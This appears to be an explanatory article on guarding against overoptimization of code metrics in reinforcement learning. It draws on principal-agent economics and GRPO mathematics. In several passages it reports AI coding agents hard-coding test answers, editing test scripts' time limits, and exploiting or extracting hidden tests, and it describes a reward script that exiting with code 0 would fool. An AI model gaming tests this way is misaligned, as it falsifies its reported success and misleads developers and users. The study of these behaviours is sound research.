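# Weak incentives, reward caps and pass/fail thresholds as guards against overoptimizing code metrics

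## How code models are scored, and what the scores leave out

Language models that write programs learn much of their skill from scores that are calculated automatically. Usually the score is whether a program passes its tests; sometimes it is how fast the program runs, or how many warnings an analysis tool prints about it. People who use the code also want it to be readable, reliable on unexpected inputs and easy to change later, but the scores capture very little of this. If a developer keeps optimizing a model for such a metric, the quality it is meant to measure may stop improving or start to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. The obvious response is to measure more, but developers can also deliberately weaken the incentive, so that the model gains less reward from each further improvement in the metric. Economists developed a version of this idea for employees whose pay depends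 on only part of their job, and machine learning has several similar techniques. It is far from clear how much these techniques protect the qualities that no score covers.

### From test results to a changed model

The model being trained is called a *policy*. Given a task, it assigns a probability to every program it could write. Reinforcement learning usually trains the policy by repeating a cycle. The developer takes a batch of tasks from a large stock and draws several programs for each task from the policy. An isolated computer environment, or sandbox, runs each program against the task's tests, and a short script turns the outcome into a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-reward programs more probable and low-reward programs less probable.

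The script can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a teaching version in about two dozen lines. That version saves the program to a file, runs the test command with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if the command ends with exit code 0 (the usual signal of success) and 0 otherwise. Since the exit code is the only evidence that the program works, a solution file that ended the test process with code 0 before any test ran would also earn the full reward. The textbook warns that production systems need much more protection than this version has.

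The step from rewards to changed probabilities is the job of the training algorithm, and a widely used one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO compares each program only with the other programs that the policy wrote for the same task. It calculates an *advantage* for each:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the program's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. The advantage is therefore how far a program's reward is above or below the group's mean, measured in standard deviations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives typical settings: 16 samples per question, 32 questions per training step, and, for competition programming problems, a reward from running the answer against a fixed set of test cases. The objective multiplies each advantage by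 the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, so making an answer more likely raises the objective when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. The objective also limits how much one update can gain from that ratio, and subtracts a small penalty for distance from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose a model must write a function that reads a date in any of several common notations and returns it in one standard form. The tests are ten date strings with their correct answers, all visible to the model. Of 100 programs that the policy writes, 18 are correct, 2 special-case the tests by looking up the ten strings in a table of stored answers, and 80 fail. Each program gets a pass/fail reward r, which is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is then 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.20)/0.40 =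 2 and each failing one has (0 − 0.20)/0.40 = −0.5. The update reinforces each of the two lookup tables as strongly as each of the 18 correct programs. The lookup tables are *false passes*, programs that pass the scoring tests but are wrong, and the formula treats them the same as correct programs because the only information it uses about a program is r.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, because the spread is then small. This matters for hard tasks, where few answers pass. If only 1 of the 100 date programs passed, its advantage would be about 9.95, five times what each passing program had before. If that program happened to be a lookup table, GRPO would reinforce a fake solution most strongly. When every program in a group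 passes, or every one fails, there is no difference to learn from, and *CUA-SWE* (2026), which applies GRPO to repairing applications, assigns such groups an advantage of zero. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports training a test-writing agent by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and with the drift penalty set to 0.

Partial credit is useful in practice because groups with uniform rewards waste computation. A *pass-rate reward* is the fraction of tests that a program passes. *SETA* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.2 to this fraction for passing every test, so a date parser that passes 7 of 10 tests would earn 0.7 and one that passes all 10 would earn 1.2. In its environments, this change raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%.

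Developers can also apply a reward without training, by sampling n programs and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n*. If a lookup table ties for the top score, this method may well keep it.

### What each metric misses

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and found that rewards from running code are still the dominant kind in reinforcement learning for software. Researchers also use rewards based on coverage, similarity to a reference solution and learned preferences. The survey authors explain that a single number works poorly because correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete, and a program can have one without the others. The table lists the common automatic scores and what they leave out.

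| Code metric | What the computer calculates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Whether the code parses | Whether the program does the task |
| Tests passed | Results on the chosen inputs | Behaviour on other inputs; readability; ease of change |
| Speed-up | Running time against a reference program | Clarity; speed on inputs outside the timing set |
| Coverage | Share of lines or branches that a test suite executes | Whether the tests would catch a wrong result |
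| Analyzer warnings | Violations of a tool's rules | Whether the code works; whether its design is simple |
| Complexity score | Number of branches and similar counts | Security; sensible naming |
| Similarity to a reference | Overlap in tokens or syntax tree | Whether the part that differs breaks the program |

How much a gap in the right-hand column matters depends on the alternative training signal. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained the code model DiffuCoder on several of these rewards separately. As one would expect, the model scored lower on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench when rewarded only for parsable code (7.3) than when rewarded for passing tests (14.9). But with a reward from the Python analyzer Pylint, which never runs the code, it scored 15.5. On the easier HumanEval problems, it scored 67.1 with the Pylint reward and 53.9 with the test reward.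 They attribute this to hard tasks on which almost every sampled program failed its tests, so the test reward, though more faithful, gave the model almost nothing to learn from. For a second model, the benefits were smaller and depended on the benchmark.

An analyzer score is still a poor proxy for good design. In *SWE-CI* (2026), models' solutions did well on Pylint's score but fell behind human solutions to the same problems on a maintainability index. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites evidence that total complexity can fall while vulnerabilities rise. Tests catch only the errors that their inputs trigger. *CodeMidas* (2026), which uses GRPO on test results, notes that larger test suites have exposed wrong programs that the original suites accepted. Even a flawless test suite would not measure most of what the table's right-hand column lists. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) concludes from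 628 studies that passing tests reveals little about whether code is readable, efficient or secure.

### Neglect and reward hacking

*Neglect* is the decay of a quality because nothing rewards it. The metric correctly records that a program passes, but it doesn't measure that quality. Among the 18 correct date parsers, some might keep a plain list of notations that a colleague can easily extend, while others pack everything into one long pattern that is hard to change safely. All 18 have an advantage of 2, so the reward favours neither design directly. But if the clear version is a little longer and has a few more places where errors can occur, it will pass slightly less often, and its share of the policy's output will shrink with each update.

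DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the first model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is an example of this. Its reward covered the correctness of the final answer and the use of the required tags, with no constraint on the reasoning in between. During training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which made the text more readable and lowered performance slightly. This small loss suggests that readability and accuracy traded off to some degree, and that a reward for accuracy alone would keep favoring accuracy over readability. The nearest parallel in code, rather than prose, is a case in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) where a human's version and an agent's version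 both pass their tests but a later change succeeds only on the human's. That comparison does not isolate training as the cause.

*Reward hacking* is earning the reward without doing the intended task, which makes the score itself false. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark that makes reward hacking easy, which the researchers used to count how often it happened. They gave each coding agent 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could open and edit all four. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, as *hidden tests* that the agents did not know about.

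On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in one submission, Anthropic's Claude Code in three and Google's Gemini CLI in none. In one run, Gemini removed the time limit from the testing script, although the program it submitted was correct. The remaining nine problems had flawed tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents hard-coded answers far more often on these: Codex on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the increase makes sense, because some of them are close to impossible to pass honestly, while hard-coded answers can still pass.

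Gabor and colleagues also found that Claude Code submitted what they call a heuristic solution on 30 of the 145 sound problems. One such program might work through small inputs but return a fixed guess for large ones. They class this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it might be a best effort. Three of those programs also passed the hidden tests. The three agents ran on models from 2025. In a separate comparison that extended to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers saw no significant trend over time. Hacking did become rarer among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they could not rule out that it had moved to problems harder than those in their set. These were finished products, not models in training, so the counts show what a training reward may have to deal with, but not how fast training would make it more common.

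Models also rely on visible tests when told not to. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks with and without the tests in the prompt. The models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt without the tests and 37.2% to 54.7% with them. The second range includes runs whose instructions forbade using the tests. Some of the gain surely comes from tests clarifying a vague request, but a score on visible tests still overstates what the model could do from the description alone.

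Models can also hack measures other than tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types of hack, including gaming coverage, squeezing code under a complexity threshold, flooding a file with comments to pass a style check, and altering a timeout when the task was to make the code faster. Hacking and neglect need different remedies. More tests would expose the two lookup tables among the hundred date programs, but no number of tests would show which of the 18 correct parsers a colleague could extend.

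By June 2026, cheating had made one leading model's abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts as cheating any gain from bugs in the test environment or from strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same software. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) with those attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.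 METR regards none of these figures as robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A training reward that fails to detect cheating also counts it as success, and so reinforces it.

A developer who cannot fix the score can still weaken the optimization in four ways. She can penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as, cap the score so that improvement beyond a set level adds no reward, reduce a graded score to pass or fail, or stop early by training for fewer steps or choosing from fewer samples.

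## Why economists weaken rewards when important work goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin their case for weaker rewards with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected the money to make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Earlier theory treated a job as a single task and could not explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom added a second task, which let them work out when the critics are right.

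### A job with two tasks

Take a programmer whose job is to fix reported bugs and to keep the code easy to change. Her employer can count the bugs she fixes, although the count is a noisy measure of her effort because some bugs are much harder than others. He has no measure of how easy the code is to change. She puts effort a1 into fixing bugs and effort a2 into the structure of the code, and he pays her

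wage = b0 + b1·x, where x = a1 + noise

b0 is a fixed salary, x is her measured performance, and b1 is the *reward rate*, the amount her pay rises for each unit of x. A low-powered incentive has a small b1. The wage is linear in x because a worker could game a quota by moving sales or repairs from one month to the next.

The model needs four more quantities. B(a1, a2) is what the work is worth to the employer, and C(a1, a2) is what the effort costs the programmer, expressed in money. The variance of the noise is s², and r is her aversion to risk (not the reward r in the GRPO formula). Noise makes her income uncertain, so the wage is worth less to her than its average. In money terms, her payoff is

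b0 + b1·a1 − C(a1, a2) − ½·r·s²·b1²

The last term is the risk premium, the amount she would give up to have a guaranteed income instead. Doubling the reward rate quadruples this premium.

Subscripts on B and C stand for rates of change. B1 and B2 are the value of a little more effort on each task, and C1 and C2 are the cost to her of that effort. C11 and C22 are how quickly C1 and C2 rise as she does more of the same task. C12 is how much effort on one task changes the cost of a little more effort on the other. If fixing bugs leaves her with less time and energy for the structure of the code, C12 is positive and the tasks compete. If fixing bugs in a module teaches her how to simplify it, C12 may be negative, and work on one task makes the other easier.

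The programmer chooses the efforts that maximize her payoff, so C1 = b1 and C2 = 0. She fixes bugs until the burden of a little more effort would equal the extra pay. She also improves the structure of the code, which earns her nothing extra, until doing more would start to be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she reaches this point only after doing some of the work, since people often enjoy a job up to some limit.

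Suppose the employer now wants one more unit of a1. Differentiating the programmer's two conditions shows that he must raise b1 by C11 − C12²/C22 to get it, and that her effort on the second task will change by −C12/C22. He looks for the rate that maximizes the joint gain of both parties, B − C − ½·r·s²·b1², because b0 only divides that gain between them. At the best rate, the net benefit of the extra unit equals the cost of the extra risk:

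(B1 − b1) − B2·C12/C22 = r·s²·b1·(C11 − C12²/C22)

The bracket on the left is the value of the extra bug fixing minus what it costs the programmer. The next term is the value lost on the second task. Solving for b1 gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result for the case where the employer cannot measure task 2:

b1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, with B1 = B2 = 1, and C11 = C22 = 1. The table shows the best rate for three values of C12, first with r·s² = 1 and then with no risk. The middle columns show the change in each effort from its level under a fixed wage when r·s² = 1.

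| How the tasks interact | C12 | Best rate | Change in a1 | Change in a2 | Best rate without risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for effort | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| They are independent | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 | 1.50 |

The last column separates two reasons for a weak incentive. A risk-averse worker needs compensation for uncertain pay, which lowers the best rate in every row. Competition between the tasks lowers it further, and would do so even if the worker did not mind risk or the employer counted fixed bugs perfectly. In the first row, the best rate without risk is half of what a bug fix is worth.

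When the tasks compete, setting the rate too high shrinks the joint gain over a fixed wage and can turn it into a loss. The gain is about 0.095 at a rate of 0.29. It falls to 0.042 if the employer overlooks the second task and pays 0.50, the right rate for independent tasks. Above about 0.57, the incentive is worse than a fixed wage, and at a rate of 1 the loss is 0.5.

The best rate also depends on how much the unmeasured task matters. If B2 were 2 instead of 1, the best rate for competing tasks would be zero, and if B2 were 3, it would be −0.29, a charge for every bug fixed. This would hardly be practical, since the programmer could avoid the charge by not reporting her fixes. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when workers can lower their measured performance without any loss to themselves, the employer may do best to offer no incentive, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

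### When a fixed wage is best

The best rate can also be zero under less unusual conditions. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous, attentive to detail and generous with advice. Contracts for this kind of work rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive.

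They assume that the contractor finds an hour on either task equally tiring, so only his total hours matter to him. For a fixed fee, he will work until he starts to mind the work. He doesn't care how he divides those hours, so he is content to do some of both tasks, as the homeowner wishes. With even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his hours on speed. If a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner, any positive bonus rate destroys the value of the contract. A negative rate is no better, because he would then neglect speed and work fewer hours in total. The best rate is therefore exactly zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

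This is an extreme case. Few real jobs have tasks that are perfect substitutes, and a small bonus does not usually make workers drop all other work. But the three assumptions behind it help show when weak incentives make sense: the tasks compete for the worker's effort, the employer cannot do without the unmeasured task, and the worker does some of that task unpaid.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also looked for these patterns in existing contracts. Fast-food chains owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Under the theory, the contracts differ because a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and has a reason to protect it, while a salaried manager with a large sales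 bonus might let it decline. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show what would have happened if the chains had paid their managers more for sales.

### A metric that points in the wrong direction

The programmer's bug count was noisy, but it did measure something the employer wanted. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, by the economist George Baker (2002), models a different problem, in which the metric responds to the wrong things. The paper describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. The simplest version of the model leaves out noise because distortion alone is enough to justify a weak incentive.

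Write a = (a1, a2) for the worker's efforts, counted from what she would do for a fixed wage, so that a negative number means doing less than that. The value of her work is f·a = f1·a1 + f2·a2, and the metric is g·a = g1·a1 + g2·a2. The cost of effort is ½(a1² + a2²), so neither task makes the other more tiring. If the employer pays b for each point of the metric, the worker's best choice is a = b·g. She divides her effort according to g, whatever f is. The joint gain is then b·(f·g) − ½·b²·|g|², where |g|² = g1² + g2², and the rate that maximizes it is

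b = f·g / |g|²

Suppose an employer pays a programmer by the number of lines she adds to a codebase. Task 1 is writing new features and task 2 is simplifying old code. They are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). But simplifying code removes lines, so let g = (1, −0.5). Then f·g = 0.5 and |g|² = 1.25, and the best rate is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

| Rate b | Efforts (a1, a2) | Metric | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Joint gain |
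|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, −0.4) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

As the rate rises from 0.4 to 1, the joint gain falls from 0.1 to −0.125, but someone who watched only the metric would see steady improvement, since it more than doubles. At a rate of 1, the employer would do better with no incentive.

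If the employer could pay for value directly, the programmer would choose a = (1, 1), and the joint gain would be 1. With this metric, even the best rate achieves only a tenth of that. Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* that this fraction is the square of the cosine of the angle between f and g. The rate determines how much effort the programmer makes in the direction of g, but only a different metric can change the direction. Budde also shows that the angle is the right index only for simple costs like these, and needs adjusting when effort on one task affects the cost of another.

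The same formula covers manipulation. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, the worker can raise the metric either by doing the main task or by doing a second activity that is worthless to the employer. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the best rate is 0.5, and the employer still pays for some worthless activity. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers demanding targets for selling extra products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and much greater damage to its reputation.

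The result is different when the metric omits a task. Let f = (1, 1) as before, but g = (1, 0), so that simplifying code has no effect on the metric. The best rate is then 1, a full-strength incentive. The employer gets only half of the possible gain because nobody pays for the second task, but weakening the incentive on the first would not recover any of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same rate for independent tasks without risk. So a metric's leaving something out is not enough to justify a weaker incentive. Raising the metric must also make the missing quality worse, either because the two compete for effort or because the metric itself penalizes the quality.

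### What happened in the factories

Testing whether workers sacrifice unmeasured quality is hard, because a researcher has to measure something the employer does not, without the workers noticing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in China's Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting components into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them.

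Each session began with a baseline round, usually lasting a day. In the next round, a randomly chosen half of the workers could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% higher than normal output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of base pay. The other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Meanwhile, inspectors secretly checked everything the workers made and counted the defects.

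Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The simple averages show a smaller increase in defects, from 1.2% of all possible defects in the letter rounds to 1.6% in the bonus rounds, and the difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06). The 72.4% estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker with herself. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the recorded hours, so the researchers added a tiny constant before taking logarithms. They report that the size of the constant does not affect their results, but the direction of the effect still seems more certain than its size.

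The effect also depended heavily on how the factory already paid its workers. Among workers with a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already paid for each unit they produced (a piece rate), output rose by only 3.7%, and the defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again report a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

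Piece rates may still harm quality. In the theory, a worker on a piece rate has already shifted effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus shifts less. Hong and colleagues tentatively suggest that these workers were already producing close to their limit. But the researchers could not assign base pay at random, and the factories with different pay systems also had different jobs, so differences other than pay may have contributed.

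Output still rose after subtracting defects, so the bonus did not clearly make the factories worse off. The researchers did not study whether the bonus was profitable, which would depend on what a defect costs. The extra output may justify the defects if a bad clock only needs replacing, but a defect in an alarm could cost far more than the extra units are worth.

Other researchers have found little or no loss of quality. In a 2012 study that Hong and colleagues describe, Hossain and List offered a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, but for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no evidence that workers traded quality for quantity. A well-known study of workers who installed car windshields for a piece rate is similar, because the installers had to replace any faulty windshield at their own cost. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the rewarded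 results without harming the others.

One likely explanation for these mixed results is that people behave differently when someone can see their unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees for submitting reports on time. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not suffer. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. Employees who expect to stay in a job may likewise maintain qualities of their work that others can see, even if no contract rewards them. The standard theory therefore applies best to qualities that nobody observes.

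### Where the advice fails

The clearest exception is in the last row of the first table, where the tasks help each other. Rewarding the measured task then also produces more of the unmeasured one, so the best rate rises to 0.86. Without risk it is 1.5, more than the measured task alone is worth, because the employer is also paying for its effect on the other task. This exception depends on one task making the other easier for the worker. Bug-free code that is also easy to change may be worth far more than the two qualities separately, but Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the formula has no separate term for that kind of interaction. An employer therefore needs to know whether the tasks make each other easier, and may not be able to tell without measuring both at least once.

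A second exception arises when measuring quality costs little. Holmström explains that an employer can encourage work that is hard to measure in two ways: by paying workers according to a measure of it, or by lowering the reward for the work that competes with it. Suppose the programmer's two tasks compete as in the first row of the table, but the employer obtains a measure of code quality as precise as the bug count. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula then gives a rate of 0.40 for each task. The best rate for fixing bugs rises from 0.29 because rewarding quality keeps the programmer from neglecting it. With a perfect measure of quality, the rates would be 0.50 for bugs and 0.75 for quality.

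These numbers apply when the new measure is noisy but workers can't game it. If they can, paying for it may do harm, and *Misaligned Agents* (2026) warns that stronger incentives on a poorly measured part of a manager's job would increase both gaming and the misuse of resources. Combining several measures can help. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows that enough informative measures, suitably weighted, can remove the distortion entirely. But those weights may make the total score very noisy, in which case it is better to accept some distortion.

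Employers can also divide tasks by how easy they are to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when two workers share many small tasks, it is best to give one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives, and the other worker the rest with weak incentives. The first worker then has no unmeasured work to neglect. An employer can also forbid some activities that compete for a worker's attention, which may be easier than measuring the neglected work.

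Strong incentives can even help reveal whether unmeasured work is worthwhile. In the model in *The Provision of High-powered Incentives under Multitasking* (Daido and Murooka, 2022), an experienced employee knows whether an unmeasured task is worthwhile, and a colleague watches her before deciding whether to help with it. If the measured task carries a large bonus, she will give up that bonus only for something valuable, so the colleague can learn from her choice. This can justify a large bonus, but only if someone can see what she does and act on it.

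The advice also fails when the worker would do none of the unmeasured task without pay. Weakening the reward for fixing bugs helps the structure of the code only because the programmer cares somewhat about it and has more time for it when fixing bugs pays less. If she doesn't care at all, a2 is zero at any positive rate, so a weaker incentive can't raise it. The best rate in the example then rises from 0.29 to 0.50, the same as if fixing bugs were her only task. A lower rate would only make her fix fewer bugs.

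## What counts as incentive strength in training a model

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the economists' advice to machine learning. They compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, details take effort to specify, and some conduct cannot be verified. Developers face much the same obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. In their example, rewarding a self-driving car for arriving quickly is fairly easy, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard, so the developer may do best to reward speed less strongly than she could.

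For a code model, the same advice would be to reward passing tests less, but it isn't obvious what "less" means here. A programmer can compare her rate of pay with the effort required, whereas a model's reward is only a number. Halving that number may have a large effect or none, depending on the training method.

### Reward size and penalty size

With a KL penalty, the developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

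average reward − β·KL

where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model. If she multiplies every reward by c, this becomes

c·(average reward) − β·KL = c·(average reward − (β/c)·KL)

The c in front of the bracket does not change which policy is best, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. The strength of the incentive is therefore the ratio of the reward to β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) accordingly call 1/β the "reward strength" in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*.

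They illustrate it with a model that answers a political question in a left-leaning way 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If β is 1 and the reward equals the user's values, the best policy answers neutrally only 23% of the time. With rewards of 3 and 0, the share rises to 69%. The policy depends only on the gap between the rewards divided by β, so keeping the original rewards and reducing β to a third would have the same effect. The example also shows a drawback of weak incentives, which is that they preserve the reference model's faults as well as its strengths.

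If β is zero, nothing is weighed against the reward, so multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A smaller reward at most makes training slower.

### What GRPO's division cancels

In GRPO, halving every reward halves both a program's distance from the group's mean and the standard deviation that divides it, so the advantage stays the same. If a pass in the date-parser example earns 0.5 instead of 1, the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.20. A passing program's advantage is (0.5 − 0.10)/0.20 = 2, as before. Some versions, such as the one in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the advantage changes slightly.

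In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the probabilities that GRPO training converges to when a question has two possible answers. In the limit of large groups, these depend on β, the reference model and which answer has the higher reward, but not on how much higher it is. The table applies their formula to a better answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time. β is 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library in early 2025. The middle column shows the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty.

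| Reward gap between the answers | Share of the better answer, ordinary KL penalty | Share of the better answer, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 27.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 99.9% |

Halving the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 halves the better answer's share in the middle column but doesn't change it in the last. With groups of two, GRPO's figure would be about 96% for any gap. The analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update and assumes only two answers, while real questions have far more. The cancellation doesn't depend on these simplifications because it follows from the formula for the advantage.

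β still matters because GRPO subtracts the penalty after the division. Vojnovic and Yun show that the division in effect multiplies β by the spread of the rewards. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the programs pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass, so a fixed β weighs only a fifth as much, relative to the reward, in the second case. The incentive grows stronger as the policy converges, without the developer changing anything.

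Some developers leave out the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. Without the division, the size of the reward relative to β matters again, as Vojnovic and Yun confirm. A developer who wants to weaken an incentive by shrinking the reward therefore has to know whether her training code includes the division.

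Bay and Yearick also show that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. They prove that, for a pass/fail reward, GRPO's update on a task is the contrast between its passing and failing programs multiplied by the standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation. For the same contrast, a group with one passing program in eight moves the policy 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% as far without the division. For 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they calculate that extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

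Economic theory recommends roughly the opposite, a reward rate that falls as the measure gets noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread amplifies the noise in the update. If eight programs are equally fast and their measured times differ only by chance, the one with the luckiest timing still gets a full-sized advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards were noisy scores from a learned model, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. Measured speed-ups are closer to the noisy scores, and reliable pass/fail tests are closer to the sparse, noise-free rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, interpreting it as a way of adapting the step size to each question.

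When a reward has several parts, halving only the part for passing tests changes the balance between them. But a part with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose a developer adds 0.01 for passing a style check, and half the programs in each group pass it. If half the programs in a group also pass their tests, independently of style, the style bonus changes a program's advantage by about 0.02. If every program passes its tests, style is the only source of variation, so the same bonus gives programs that pass the style check an advantage of +1 and those that fail it −1.

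Bonuses that depend on the rest of the group behave differently. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for differing from the other samples. Subtracting the group mean removes such a bonus entirely in groups of two and leaves three sevenths of its proper weight in groups of eight.

A developer who uses GRPO with a single code metric therefore has to weaken the incentive by some means other than rescaling the reward. She can raise β, train or sample less, or change the shape of the reward. A cap changes the shape by giving all programs that score above it the same reward, so there is no difference between them, however small, that dividing by the standard deviation could magnify.

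### Wang and Huang's model of neglected qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to argue that a strong incentive must harm the unmeasured qualities. They describe an output by N numbers, q1, …, qN, each standing for a quality such as correctness, speed or readability. The evaluation scores only the first K of them. The AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, and each quality increases with the effort put into it, with diminishing returns.

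The user gives quality i a weight wi, and the evaluation gives each scored quality a weight vi. Wang and Huang assume that the model behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

scored quality: λ·vi + (1 − λ)·wi

unscored quality: (1 − λ)·wi

λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than what the user wants, drives behaviour. At λ = 0, the model would divide its effort just as the user wishes.

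The proof uses the ratio of each weight to the user's own. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unscored quality and higher for a scored one, because vi is positive. At the best division of effort, one more unit of effort adds the same weighted benefit whichever quality receives it. If some unscored quality received at least as much effort as the user would choose, every other unscored quality would too, and every scored quality would receive more, because its relative weight is higher. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. So every unscored quality receives less effort than the user would choose, provided that every quality receives some.

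An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 units of effort are divided between passing tests and clear structure, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The user values both equally (w1 = w2 = 1), but the evaluation scores only passing tests. The best division of effort is then proportional to the squares of the weights.

| λ | Evaluation's weight on tests | Effort on tests | Effort on structure | Value to the user |
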